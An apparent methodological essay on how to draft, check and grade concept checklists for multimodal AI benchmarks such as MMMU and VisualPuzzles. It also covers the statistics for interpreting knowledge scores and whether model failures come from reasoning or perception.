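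People who check a machine-drafted checklist will probably find many problems. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria that people and models wrote for judging AI responses. Five automatic methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria they produced matched no human criterion. In one example, the task was to write code that converts every possible database query from one language to another. The human criteria required the response to admit that this is unrealistic, whereas the model's criteria required particular software libraries. Judging criteria are more open-ended than the concepts behind a physics problem, so machine-drafted checklists may well match human ones more closely.

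Asking for several drafts helps if they differ enough. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), which studied criteria drawn from documents, found that varying how a model searches for criteria added substantially more coverage than generating more criteria. The resulting pool contained 87.6% of the reference criteria, but when a model had to pick the best 60 without seeing the reference, its selection contained only 34.9%. Merged drafts are therefore most useful when a competent person selects from them.

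### Who should do the checking

MMMU covers 30 college subjects, and Song and colleagues don't describe their two annotators' training. Anyone can spot a repeated question, but it takes a background in finance to judge whether the key for Arbitrage Pricing Theory is correct or whether the list omits something. Even the college seniors who took MMMU in their own subjects got more than a tenth of the questions wrong.

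In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the rules for valid figures to spot. Most errors in a checklist's answer keys are probably of the second kind.

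Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

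### How a draft influences its checkers

The radiologists' results suggest a more general problem: people who see a machine's answer first tend to adopt it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this with 410 annotators who labeled the themes in quotes from community conversations. When five annotators worked without help, a majority applied only 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. When they saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the figure was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the labels appeared on screen. The share that all five applied rose from 8% to as much as 38%. The suggestions didn't save time.

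Some of this may be real improvement, since annotators can miss a theme and recognize it when someone points it out. The task was also subjective, and specialists might have resisted the suggestions more. But annotators who see the same draft will agree more whether or not the draft is right, so part of the 87.8% may reflect GPT-4o's influence on both of them. The model that wrote the draft also benefits. GPT-4's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against labels from unassisted annotators and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. Human review may therefore not remove GPT-4o's advantage on answer keys that it wrote.

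Beck and colleagues tried offering some workers a bonus for accuracy, but it made no meaningful difference. They also required some workers to supply the right value whenever they rejected a figure. These workers let more errors through, though overall accuracy barely changed because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Workers who were skeptical of AI did better than enthusiasts. Checklist annotators face the same temptation to let errors through, because approving a question takes less effort than rewriting its answer key. To reduce that temptation, one person could flag problems and another could fix them.

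A stronger safeguard is to have people record their own labels before they see the model's, as annotators did in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker. The model was still useful because it identified things that people had overlooked. For example, it labeled the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker is a vegetarian.

### Checking the benchmark question first

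Checking the checklist doesn't help if the benchmark question itself is faulty. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that knows every concept and reasons well will pass the checklist but be marked wrong on the question, which looks like faulty reasoning. The portfolio question that GPT-4V failed may be such a case. GPT-4V would probably pass a concept question about optimal portfolios, and the checklist would then wrongly indicate faulty reasoning.

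Ma, Rayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks*, show how common such faults can be. They audited InfoSeek and E-VQA, two benchmarks in which a model must identify something in a picture and look up a fact about it. The benchmark's own reference articles did not support the stated answer for about 22% of InfoSeek questions and 1% of E-VQA questions. They also classed 47% of InfoSeek questions and 59% of E-VQA questions as ambiguous, such as "How big can this plant become?", which could refer to height or diameter.

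Their repair has four steps:

1. Check whether the reference source supports the stated answer.
2. Correct the answer if the source contradicts it, and drop the question if the source has no answer.
3. Add whatever detail an ambiguous question lacks.
4. Confirm that the new wording has a single supported answer and doesn't give it away.

The repairs changed which system scored higher. On the original InfoSeek questions, the ReflectiVA system beat the IBA system by 37.3% to 34.5%. On the repaired versions, IBA won by 42.4% to 38.1%.

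These rates don't carry over to MMMU. Models did most of the auditing, and InfoSeek has an unusual flaw, since its answers come from one database and its reference articles from Wikipedia. But in *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) examined 18 benchmarks, including MMMU, and found 695 questions that all 12 of their models got wrong. Of these, 27.8% had wrong reference answers, ambiguous wording or unreliable scoring. This matters for knowledge checklists because the questions that models fail are the ones researchers want to explain.

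Some of these faults take little effort to find. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) proposes looking for them in the answers that models have already given. According to one of Yuan and colleagues' warning signs, someone should check the reference answer if more than half of the models' responses agree on a different one.

### A workable protocol

The following procedure combines these safeguards. It needs two checkers with training in the subject and a third person to settle disagreements.

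1. **Test the benchmark question.** Both checkers answer it from the image and text without seeing the reference answer. If either gets a different answer, the third person finds out why, and repairs or drops the question if it is at fault.
2. **List the concepts.** Each checker writes out a solution and notes the concepts it uses, still without seeing the machine's draft.
3. **Review the draft.** The checkers compare it with their own notes and separately record a decision on each criterion for each concept question. They move skill questions to a second list.
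4. **Settle and correct.** The third person resolves disagreements, rewrites faulty answer keys and adds missing questions.
5. **Plant some errors.** Before the review, someone else removes a needed question from a few drafts and alters an answer key in a few others. The share that the checkers catch is a direct measure of how good the check is.
6. **Publish the decisions.** The report includes the counts for each criterion, with kappa and its confidence interval, and the number of questions that the checkers added, removed and changed.

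Another specialist, who never sees the drafts, should write a complete checklist for each of perhaps 20 randomly chosen benchmark questions. Comparing these independent lists with the checked ones gives an estimate of how much the main procedure misses. Suppose the independent lists contain 80 concepts and the checked lists include 68 of them. The checked lists then lack 12, or 15%, of the concepts that the specialist considered necessary.

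The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many concepts both lists lack. If the lists were independent, the total number of concepts would be about 78 × 80 / 68 ≈ 92. Together the lists contain 90, so about two would be missing from both. The real number missing is probably higher, because a concept that one specialist takes for granted is easy for another to overlook too.

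## Asking the model about each concept and grading its answers

After people have reviewed the checklist, the tester asks the model each concept question in a new conversation that contains neither the benchmark question nor any other concept question. The tester keeps the same settings throughout and asks each question several times, because a model's answers can vary between attempts.

Separate conversations matter because related facts help a model recall an answer. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, collected the facts that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned while reasoning about factual questions. They removed any that gave away the answer, then showed the rest to the model with its reasoning switched off. It answered more questions correctly than when they showed it meaningless text of similar length. In one case, Gemini had named the wrong man as the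 tenth king of Nepal, but answered correctly after seeing facts about the earlier kings. Similarly, a model that has just explained Ohm's law may recall the formula for power more easily, even if it could not recall that formula while solving the circuit problem.

The settings to keep constant include the model version, the wording of the instructions, whether the model may reason before answering, and the temperature, which controls how random its answers are. Web search should be off, because otherwise the model could look up a concept it doesn't know, such as Ohm's law.

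Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give a good example of how to repeat questions. They tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, asked each question eight times at a temperature of 1, and counted it as passed if more than half of the gradable answers were right. Eight attempts were enough to estimate the overall share of passed questions to within about a percentage point, but they are less reliable for a single concept. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, it will fail a single attempt 30% of the time and will still fail the majority rule over eight attempts 19% of the time. The count, such as five out of eight, is therefore worth recording along with the verdict.

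Calderon and colleagues also varied the questions. Rewording them made no significant difference, but GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had evidently stored when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when the question reversed it. Their facts were mostly about particular people, places and works, so the result may not carry over to scientific laws. But it suggests that a checklist could usefully include a second version of each question that leaves out the concept's name. "What is Ohm's law?" gives the name and asks for the content, whereas a benchmark question presents a situation and the model has to think of the law. A version such as "How does the voltage across a resistor depend on the current through it?" is probably more informative than a paraphrase.

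### Images and answer options

Song and colleagues asked their concept questions in text only. Adding an image would also test whether the model recognizes what the image shows, making it harder to tell whether a wrong answer comes from a missing concept. Kimi's *Introducing WorldVQA* presents a benchmark designed to test that recognition.

Even knowledge about diagrams can usually be put into words. Asking GPT-4V the text-only question "In a diagram of an abstract machine, what does a double circle mean?" would have helped show whether its error with the accept state came from faulty perception or missing knowledge.

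Free-response questions are harder to grade than multiple-choice ones, but the options in a multiple-choice question can give away the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question or any image. It reached 51% on MMMU-Pro, which has ten options per question.

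They also measured how well different formats identify the individual questions a model can answer. They used hard mathematics problems, for which software can check free responses exactly, and a score called Scott's π, which is similar to kappa. Free responses graded by a small language model with the reference answer scored 0.97. Multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because the model picked the right option for problems it couldn't solve unaided. Asking whether each option was true or false, one at a time, scored 0.43. This true/false format gave nearly the right overall accuracy, about 50% instead of 52%, but often misidentified which questions the model could answer. Those errors might not matter much for ranking models, but they matter a great deal for explaining a particular wrong answer.

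Free response is therefore the better default. Answer options are still useful when a model fails, because it can sometimes recognize a concept that it can't recall.

### Whether the model may reason first

Recalling a definition requires no reasoning, and a model that reasons could derive a concept it doesn't remember. For example, it could work out the rule for parallel resistors from Ohm's law and the fact that the currents add. For these reasons, it might seem that a test of knowledge should forbid reasoning.

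But recent evidence shows that reasoning also helps models recall simple facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) compared the same models with and without reasoning on trivia questions. Reasoning raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from 45.2% to 60.1%, but a much smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, gained only about one point. Telling models that already reason to "think step-by-step" added 0.8 points on average across two sets of factual questions.

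Calderon and colleagues tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appeared. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored at least 95% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to reliably recall a quarter to a third of them. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those it did not seem to have stored. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps models recall facts they have already stored.

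Part of the benefit of reasoning doesn't depend on what the model writes. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The model's actual reasoning helped more, but when it contained a false fact, the final answer was right 26.4% of the time, compared with 41.4% when all the facts were correct. Harder questions explain some of that gap, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

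These studies tested facts, many of them obscure, and reasoning helps most with rare ones, so the gain for well-known concepts such as Ohm's law is probably smaller. Prompting a model to reason also differs from training it to. When Calderon and colleagues prompted Google's Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, the models more often got a fact right at least once in eight attempts, but they became less consistent.

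The most sensible rule is to use the same reasoning setting for the concept questions as for the benchmark question, since the aim is to find out what knowledge the model could use while solving it. Song and colleagues tested their puzzles with and without step-by-step prompting and reported each model's better score. The prompting raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 34% to about 41%. If the two settings differ, a gap between the benchmark score and the concept answers may reflect only that difference.

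Asking about each concept both with and without reasoning is also useful. If the model can explain a concept only after reasoning, it has the concept but may not recall it when needed. If it fails both ways, missing knowledge is a much more likely explanation.

### Grading the answers

Song and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to judge whether each concept answer was correct, according to the documentation for their code. GPT-4o had also written the answer keys. Their paper does not describe how they graded the answers, and they don't report an error rate for the grading.

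An answer key makes a model a much better grader. Without one, models tend to accept wrong answers, and this accounted for more than 80% of the strongest models' grading errors in Chandak and colleagues' study. With a key, even small models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and graders showed no sign of favoring their own answers. However, Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with a single correct answer, which removed more than half of the originals. Many definitions would not pass that filter, because there are several good ways to explain a concept.

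Grading is easiest when the answer is a number. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions in image form, used GPT-5 to compare models' answers with the correct ones. GPT-5 agreed with exact rule-based software checks on 99.3% of the 70,431 answers that could be graded both ways.

Agreement is lower for answers in words. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) checks GPT-4o as a grader of quiz answers. *QuArch* (2025) covers free-response questions on computer architecture, and *Beyond Case Law* (2026) covers questions about legislation.

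| Study | Grader's agreement with people | People's agreement with each other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* | 90.2% with one rater, 86.0% with the other | 95.7% |
| *QuArch* | 89.4% with the raters' consensus | 90.9% |
| *Beyond Case Law* | 88.3% | kappa of 0.88 |

These figures don't show which kind of error the graders made. In *Beyond Case Law*, people accepted 72% of the answers. The model rejected 15% of those, but accepted only 3% of the answers that people had rejected. Its typical mistake was to reject an answer that was consistent with the facts but not specific enough. A grader like that would often report that knowledge was missing when it wasn't.

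GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake in *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a test of a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. On a scale from 0 to 2, it gave the answers an average of 1.44 for correctness, whereas people gave them 1.24. Kappa was only 0.144, so its scores matched people's little better than chance would predict. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the graders that judged most like people had kappas between 0.78 and 0.82, and people averaged 0.80 with each other. Agreement varies so much that an error rate from one study may not apply to another set of questions.

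Gaps in the answer key also cause grading errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) warns that graders given reference answers repeat the gaps in those answers, and that averaging several graders doesn't remove an error they all share. The circuit checklist's key, for example, gives power only as voltage squared divided by resistance, so a strict grader would always reject current squared times resistance, which is equally correct. The key should list both formulas.

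Grading every answer by hand takes a lot of time. Chandak and colleagues' annotators spent more than a minute on each answer, even with the reference in front of them. At one minute each, grading eight answers to each of Song and colleagues' 250 or so concept questions would take more than 33 hours per model. A reasonable compromise is to have a model grade every answer and have people regrade a random sample without seeing the model's grades. People should also check every failed answer that the tester wants to use to explain a wrong benchmark answer.

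The sample has to be fairly large. If the grader wrongly rejects 10 of 200 correct answers, the estimated error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%.

### Partly correct definitions

Calderon and colleagues' grader had a separate label for partly correct answers, such as those that were right but at a different level of detail. They left these answers out of the score because any weight given to them would be subjective. Partly correct and ungradable answers together made up less than 5% of the total, so this choice made little difference. Definitions are longer and have more parts, so partly correct answers are likely to be much more common among them.

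A grader can instead score how much of the key an answer covers. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 5 based on the main teaching points in an expert's answer. The model grader agreed fairly well with experts, with a weighted kappa of 0.655. This measure penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

But a coverage score can be high even when an answer omits the point that matters. An answer that gives the right formula for power without saying which voltage to use covers most of the key, but it omits what the model needs to avoid answering 108 watts. Averaging across concepts makes this worse, because a model that covers half the key for each of four concepts gets the same 50% as one that covers all of it for two and none for the others.

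It is better to mark in advance which points in each answer key the solution depends on. An answer passes if it contains all of those points and nothing that contradicts them. It shouldn't fail for omitting other details, such as the comparison with a rival model in the key for Arbitrage Pricing Theory. The tester can report the share of partly correct answers separately.

A model may leave out part of a concept it has learned because the question did not make clear that the part was required, so the question should ask for every essential part. For example, "Give the formula for the power a resistor dissipates, and say exactly what each quantity refers to" is fairer than "What is the formula for electrical power?" and easier to grade.

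### Calculating knowledge accuracy

Knowledge accuracy can be written as a formula. With cᵢⱼ equal to 1 if the model passes concept question j for benchmark question i and 0 if it fails, and nᵢ the number of concept questions for benchmark question i, it is

K = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ / Σᵢ nᵢ

This is the number of concept questions passed divided by the number asked. A different measure is the share of the N benchmark questions for which the model holds every concept:

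H = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ₁ × cᵢ₂ × … × cᵢₙᵢ)

The product is 1 only if the model passes the whole checklist. Suppose one benchmark question has a single concept, which the model passes, and another has four, of which it passes two. K is then 3/5 (60%) and H is 1/2 (50%). Averaging the two checklists' scores would give 75%, so authors should state which measure they use.

H is usually much lower than K. If a model has an 80% chance of knowing each concept and the chances are independent, it knows all four concepts on a list 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. It would lack at least one required concept for the other 59% of benchmark questions, even though its knowledge accuracy is 80%.

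In practice, the chances are rarely independent. A model that knows Ohm's law probably also knows the formula for power, so the concepts it lacks tend to fall on the same lists. If it always knew either all four concepts on a list or none, H would be 80%. If it never lacked more than one concept on a list, H would be 20%. More realistically, a model might know 95% of the concepts in half of its subjects and 65% in the other half. K would still be 80%, but H would be about 50%, even if the chances were independent within each subject. The tester should therefore count complete checklists directly, because K alone doesn't determine H.

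Grading errors also accumulate over a checklist. Suppose a model answers all four concept questions correctly and the grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers. If the errors are independent, about 18.5% of these checklists (1 − 0.95⁴) would wrongly show at least one missing concept. At the 15% rate in *Beyond Case Law*, the figure would be 48%.

These errors lower K much less. If the grader also wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect answers, the model with 80% knowledge accuracy would score 77%, but its share of complete checklists would fall from 41% to 35%.

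Repeating the questions reduces this problem only if the errors are independent. If the model answers each question correctly three times and the majority grade counts, a 5% false rejection rate would wrongly flag only about 3% of four-question checklists. But if the grader rejects an answer because the key lacks an equivalent formula, it will probably reject the same formula all three times. Errors can also be correlated within a checklist, for example when a grader tends to reject a model's answers because they are terse. At a 5% error rate, the share of wrongly flagged checklists could then range from 5%, if all the errors fall on the same checklists, to 20%, if each falls on a different one.

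## Comparing knowledge scores with benchmark scores

Researchers can check whether models with higher knowledge accuracy also score higher on the benchmark itself. Song and colleagues made this comparison for MMMU and VisualPuzzles. They concluded that models already have the knowledge the puzzles require, so further gains must come from better reasoning. The first conclusion holds up fairly well, but the second doesn't follow from it, and newer evidence suggests that perception is also a large obstacle.

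### The puzzles and their scores

VisualPuzzles has 1,168 multiple-choice puzzles with four options each. The team adapted 293 of them from MATH-Vision, a mathematics benchmark, and translated 224 from the logic section of the Chinese civil service exam. The rest come from textbooks, websites and two other image datasets. The team dropped any question that required advanced mathematics or specialist facts.

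There are five kinds of puzzle. The solver applies rules in algorithmic puzzles, compares relationships in analogical puzzles, and draws conclusions from premises in deductive puzzles. In inductive puzzles, the solver finds the rule behind a pattern, and in spatial puzzles, the solver pictures shapes and positions. In one easy algorithmic puzzle, the solver sees a large triangle containing seven squares and works out how many more triangles than squares there are.

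Seventy college-level volunteers each solved a random subset of the puzzles without outside help, averaging 78 seconds per puzzle. The table compares their scores with those of selected models. The 2025 figures come from Song and colleagues, and the 2026 figures come from *Vis2State* (Jin, Liu and Qian, 2026), a study of how tools help models solve visual puzzles.

| | Year | Accuracy on VisualPuzzles |
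| --- | --- | --- |
| People, 95th percentile | 2025 | 89.3% |
| People, median | 2025 | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 73.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2026 | 67.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2026 | 61.6% |
| People, 5th percentile | 2025 | 57.5% |
| o4-mini | 2025 | 57.0% |
| o1 | 2025 | 51.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11 billion parameters | 2025 | 29.4% |
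| Random guessing | | 25.0% |

In April 2025, no model reached the 5th percentile of human scores, though o4-mini missed it by half a point. Song and colleagues' project page still presents this result as current, but Gemini 3.1 Pro now scores within two points of the human median.

The human percentiles are rough because each volunteer saw only some of the puzzles, so their scores reflect luck as well as ability. On inductive puzzles, the 5th percentile is 0%, well below what guessing would give, probably because some volunteers saw only a handful of them. Luck spreads the scores out, so someone at the 5th percentile would probably have scored above 57.5% on the full set.

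Scores on MMMU have risen too. The highest score Song and colleagues listed was 78.2%, for o1. ByteDance's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) lists 87.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, 83.7% for GPT-5.2 and 81.6% for Claude Opus 4.5.

### Knowledge accuracy on the two benchmarks

The checklists for the 50 MMMU questions averaged 3.9 concept questions, compared with 1.1 for the 50 puzzles. These counts depend on how finely GPT-4o divided the concepts, but it followed the same prompt for both benchmarks. This could explain the whole difference only if GPT-4o divided MMMU's concepts more than three times as finely as those of the puzzles. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Even if checklist lengths had a standard deviation of 2 on each benchmark, the margin of error on the difference of 2.8 would be only about 0.8.

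The count for VisualPuzzles may even be too high. Asking for a list of concepts probably made GPT-4o more likely to name at least one, and the question about the definition of distance seems to be a result of this. But removing questions about technique may have lowered the count.

Song and colleagues then measured how many of the concept questions each model could answer. On VisualPuzzles, many models had a knowledge accuracy above 90%. On MMMU, most were below 60%, smaller models were often below 50%, and only the largest came close to 80%.

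Fifty questions make a small sample, especially for MMMU, where they amount to fewer than two per subject. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p of n independent questions is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 195 concept questions (50 × 3.9) and a knowledge accuracy of 60%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. But the questions are not independent, since a model that fails one question about circuits is more likely to fail another. The standard correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of questions per checklist and ρ is the correlation between results on the same checklist. If ρ is 0.3, the margin grows to about 9 points, as if there were 104 independent questions.

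There are only about 55 concept questions for VisualPuzzles. A model that answers 50 of them correctly scores 91%, with a 95% interval from about 80% to 96%.

Sampling error can't explain the gap between 90% and 60%, but it could explain small differences between models. A model at 62% on MMMU's checklists may not know more than one at 56%. Comparing two models is somewhat more precise than these margins suggest, because both answer the same questions. The margins don't include errors in the answer keys or the grading.

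Low knowledge accuracy doesn't necessarily lead to wrong answers. If a model knows each concept with a probability of 60%, independently of the others, it knows all four concepts on a list only 13% of the time. If it could answer only those questions and guessed the rest, it would score about 34% on MMMU. Yet the 20 open models whose scores Song and colleagues list average 50%. This may be partly because the missing concepts cluster in a few subjects. It is probably also because models often reach the right option without knowing every concept on the list.

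### What the correlations show

Across the open models, Song and colleagues found a correlation between knowledge accuracy and benchmark accuracy of 0.8 on MMMU and 0.4 on VisualPuzzles. A correlation of 1 would mean the two scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 that they have no linear relation. Song and colleagues take this to mean that closing knowledge gaps is central to success on MMMU, while VisualPuzzles depends more on inference.

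That reading is plausible, but a correlation across models can't establish it. Larger models usually have more knowledge, and they may also be better at perception and reasoning. If knowledge accuracy and benchmark accuracy each correlated at 0.9 with model size and were otherwise unrelated, they would correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other. The MMMU correlation could arise this way even if the extra knowledge didn't improve benchmark accuracy.

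One way to check is to calculate a partial correlation, which estimates the relation between knowledge (k) and benchmark accuracy (a) among models of the same size (s):

(rₖₐ − rₖₛ × rₐₛ) / √((1 − rₖₛ²)(1 − rₐₛ²))

If knowledge scores and MMMU scores each have a correlation of 0.7 with model size, controlling for size lowers the correlation between them from 0.8 to about 0.61. If each has a correlation of 0.85 with size, the 0.8 falls to about 0.28. Song and colleagues don't report this calculation, which would correct for size but not for differences in training.

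Models' abilities on MMMU and VisualPuzzles overlap heavily. For the 20 open models, accuracy on the two benchmarks has a correlation of about 0.89, although the puzzles require little of the knowledge that MMMU tests. This qualifies the claim that success on MMMU doesn't carry over to VisualPuzzles. Scores are much lower on the puzzles, but the models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on the other.

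The correlation of 0.4 for VisualPuzzles is also hard to interpret, but here because both sets of scores are bunched together, which shrinks correlations. Of the 20 open models, 18 score between 25% and 35% on the puzzles, not far above guessing. But the puzzle scores still correlate closely with MMMU scores, so the bunching in the knowledge scores is the more likely cause of the low correlation. With 55 concept questions, the difference between 91% and 96% is three answers.

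Noise of this kind reduces a correlation by a known amount. If the reliability of a score is the share of the variation between models that is real, the observed correlation is roughly

true correlation × √(reliability of knowledge accuracy × reliability of benchmark accuracy)

With reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.42. The 0.3 is a guess, but not an extreme one for a test on which most models score nearly perfectly.

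The small number of models also makes the correlations imprecise. With 20 models, the 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.72 for a correlation of 0.4, and from 0.55 to 0.92 for a correlation of 0.8. Several of the models belong to the same families, so the uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest. The high knowledge accuracy on VisualPuzzles is therefore better evidence that missing knowledge isn't what holds models back than the low correlation is.

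### Whether larger models do better

Song and colleagues report no clear tendency for larger models to do better on VisualPuzzles, and they repeat this in the abstract of the ICML 2026 version. They use it as one of the premises for their claim about reasoning. But comparing all the models at once mixes the effect of size with differences between model families. The following table uses their figures to compare the smallest and largest model within each family.

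| Family | Parameters (billions) | MMMU | VisualPuzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 → 72 | 53.1% → 70.2% | 31.2% → 42.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 2 → 72 | 41.1% → 64.5% | 31.3% → 34.9% |
| LLaVA-OV | 0.5 → 72 | 31.4% → 56.8% | 27.2% → 31.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 11 → 90 | 50.7% → 60.3% | 29.4% → 34.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 7 → 34 | 34.6% → 51.1% | 27.4% → 29.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7 → 13 | 36.2% → 36.4% | 26.9% → 27.6% |
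| Cambrian | 8 → 13 | 42.7% → 40.0% | 28.5% → 27.4% |

The larger model scores higher in the same six of the seven families on each benchmark. The gains on VisualPuzzles are much smaller, and some are within the margin of error, which is about 2.6 points for a single score of 30%. Still, the pattern looks more like a weak effect of model size than no effect.

Newer models show a stronger effect of scale. Jin and colleagues list 36.2% for Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters and 54.7% for the version with 235 billion. The two may differ in more than size, but the 18.5-point gap strongly suggests that scale matters. In 2025, most open models may have scored too close to chance for the effect to show.

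### Whether further gains must come from reasoning

Even if size had no effect, the conclusion about reasoning would not follow. Ruling out missing knowledge still leaves perception, composition, and the techniques that the annotators removed from the checklists as possible causes. Most of the concept questions were also about definitions, so a model may have passed them without being able to use the concepts.

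More reasoning often didn't help models in 2025, though it might be expected to if reasoning were the main obstacle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 48.3% on VisualPuzzles without its thinking mode and 48.2% with it, and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 45.0% to 42.2%. On MMMU, however, thinking raised Claude's score from 71.8% to 75.0%. Song and colleagues suggest that exploring alternatives and rechecking steps helps a model retrieve relevant facts, which fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps models recall stored facts. On VisualPuzzles, Claude did more exploring and rechecking, but this did not correlate significantly with accuracy.

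Reasoning may still be important despite these results. Claude's answers with and without thinking were very similar, so the extra text may have contained little useful reasoning. OpenAI's o1, which the company trained to reason, beat GPT-4o by more than 10 points.

Jin and colleagues tested this more directly by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash different kinds of help. Inspection tools let the model crop the image, measure colors and highlight edges. Code execution let it write and run programs. The full Vis2State method also required it to write the puzzle's facts and rules as structured data, which a program then used to find the answer without access to the image.

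| Help | Accuracy on VisualPuzzles |
| --- | --- |
| None | 61.6% |
| Code execution | 64.0% |
| Inspection tools | 72.0% |
| Both | 73.5% |
| Both, with the puzzle written down as data | 75.0% |

Inspection tools alone added 10.4 points, and code execution alone added 2.4. For this model, help with seeing produced a large gain. The comparison doesn't fully separate seeing from reasoning, because inspecting an image over several turns also gives a model more chances to reason. Running code helps with search and arithmetic but not much with working out the rule behind a pattern, so the 2.4 points probably understate how much the model would gain from better reasoning.

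The full method corrected 237 puzzles that the model had gotten wrong but introduced 80 new errors. The largest gain was on spatial puzzles, from 47.6% to 66.4%. The method reached only 47.4% on inductive puzzles, up from 38.8%.

Research on similar benchmarks also suggests that perception is a major source of failure. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2026), people who read models' reasoning steps on abstract pattern puzzles attributed about 80% of the failures to perception. *VisuRiddles* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls fine-grained perception a primary bottleneck in abstract visual reasoning.

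The gap between scores with text and image options on VisualPuzzles is weaker evidence for the same view than it seems. On hard puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 58% when the options were text and 20% when they were images. But 127 of the 145 hard puzzles with image options are inductive, and none of the 33 with text options are. The gap may therefore reflect the kind of puzzle rather than the difficulty of seeing the options.

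### Counting logical steps

Song and colleagues offer two other pieces of evidence that VisualPuzzles tests reasoning. For the first, they had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash write step-by-step solutions to 200 questions from each benchmark. People checked that the solutions were complete, and a language model helped classify each step as logical reasoning or not.

| Share of logical steps | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Average |
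| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On MMMU | 75.1% | 67.9% | 71.5% |
| On VisualPuzzles | 87.0% | 77.3% | 82.1% |

The paper describes the difference as 14.8% more logical steps, but this figure is the relative increase in the share of steps that are logical, equal to 10.6 percentage points. That share doesn't show how much reasoning a question requires. A solution with eight logical steps and three factual ones has a share of 73%. With two fewer factual steps, the share would be 89%, although the reasoning would be the same. So the result may be little more than another sign that the puzzles need less knowledge.

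The prompt also told the models to solve each question in first-order logic, a formal language for statements and deductions. This probably made more of their steps look logical on both benchmarks. GPT-4o also gets most of the puzzles wrong, so many of the solutions the researchers counted are probably wrong.

### Labeling the errors

The second piece of evidence is an analysis of 100 errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made on VisualPuzzles with thinking on. Song and colleagues attributed 56 to reasoning, 21 to perception, 17 to spatial relations or orientation, and four to misunderstanding the text or image. In the other two cases, the model refused to answer. None of the labels refers to missing knowledge, which agrees with the checklists. By contrast, Yue and colleagues attributed 29% of the GPT-4V errors they analyzed on MMMU to lack of knowledge.

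The 56% share for reasoning errors has a sampling error of about plus or minus 10 points. How the errors are labeled may matter more, since a spatial error can come from misreading a shape or from working out its rotation incorrectly. Counting all 17 spatial errors as perception errors would raise the perception share to 38%, and counting them as reasoning errors would raise the reasoning share to 73%.

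In one puzzle about chairs, Claude noted that the chairs were 180 degrees apart, decided that any of the options could be right, and chose the one with "the cleanest profile view". It may have given up on the reasoning, or it may never have seen the arrangement clearly enough to reason about it. Song and colleagues say it did not engage with the spatial arrangement, which fits either explanation.

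Jin and colleagues labeled DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's errors on the same benchmark and attributed 54.8% to perception. The newer model may reason better, leaving mostly perceptual errors, or the two teams may have defined perceptual errors differently. Telling these explanations apart would require both teams' labels for the same model.

### How well models identify types of error

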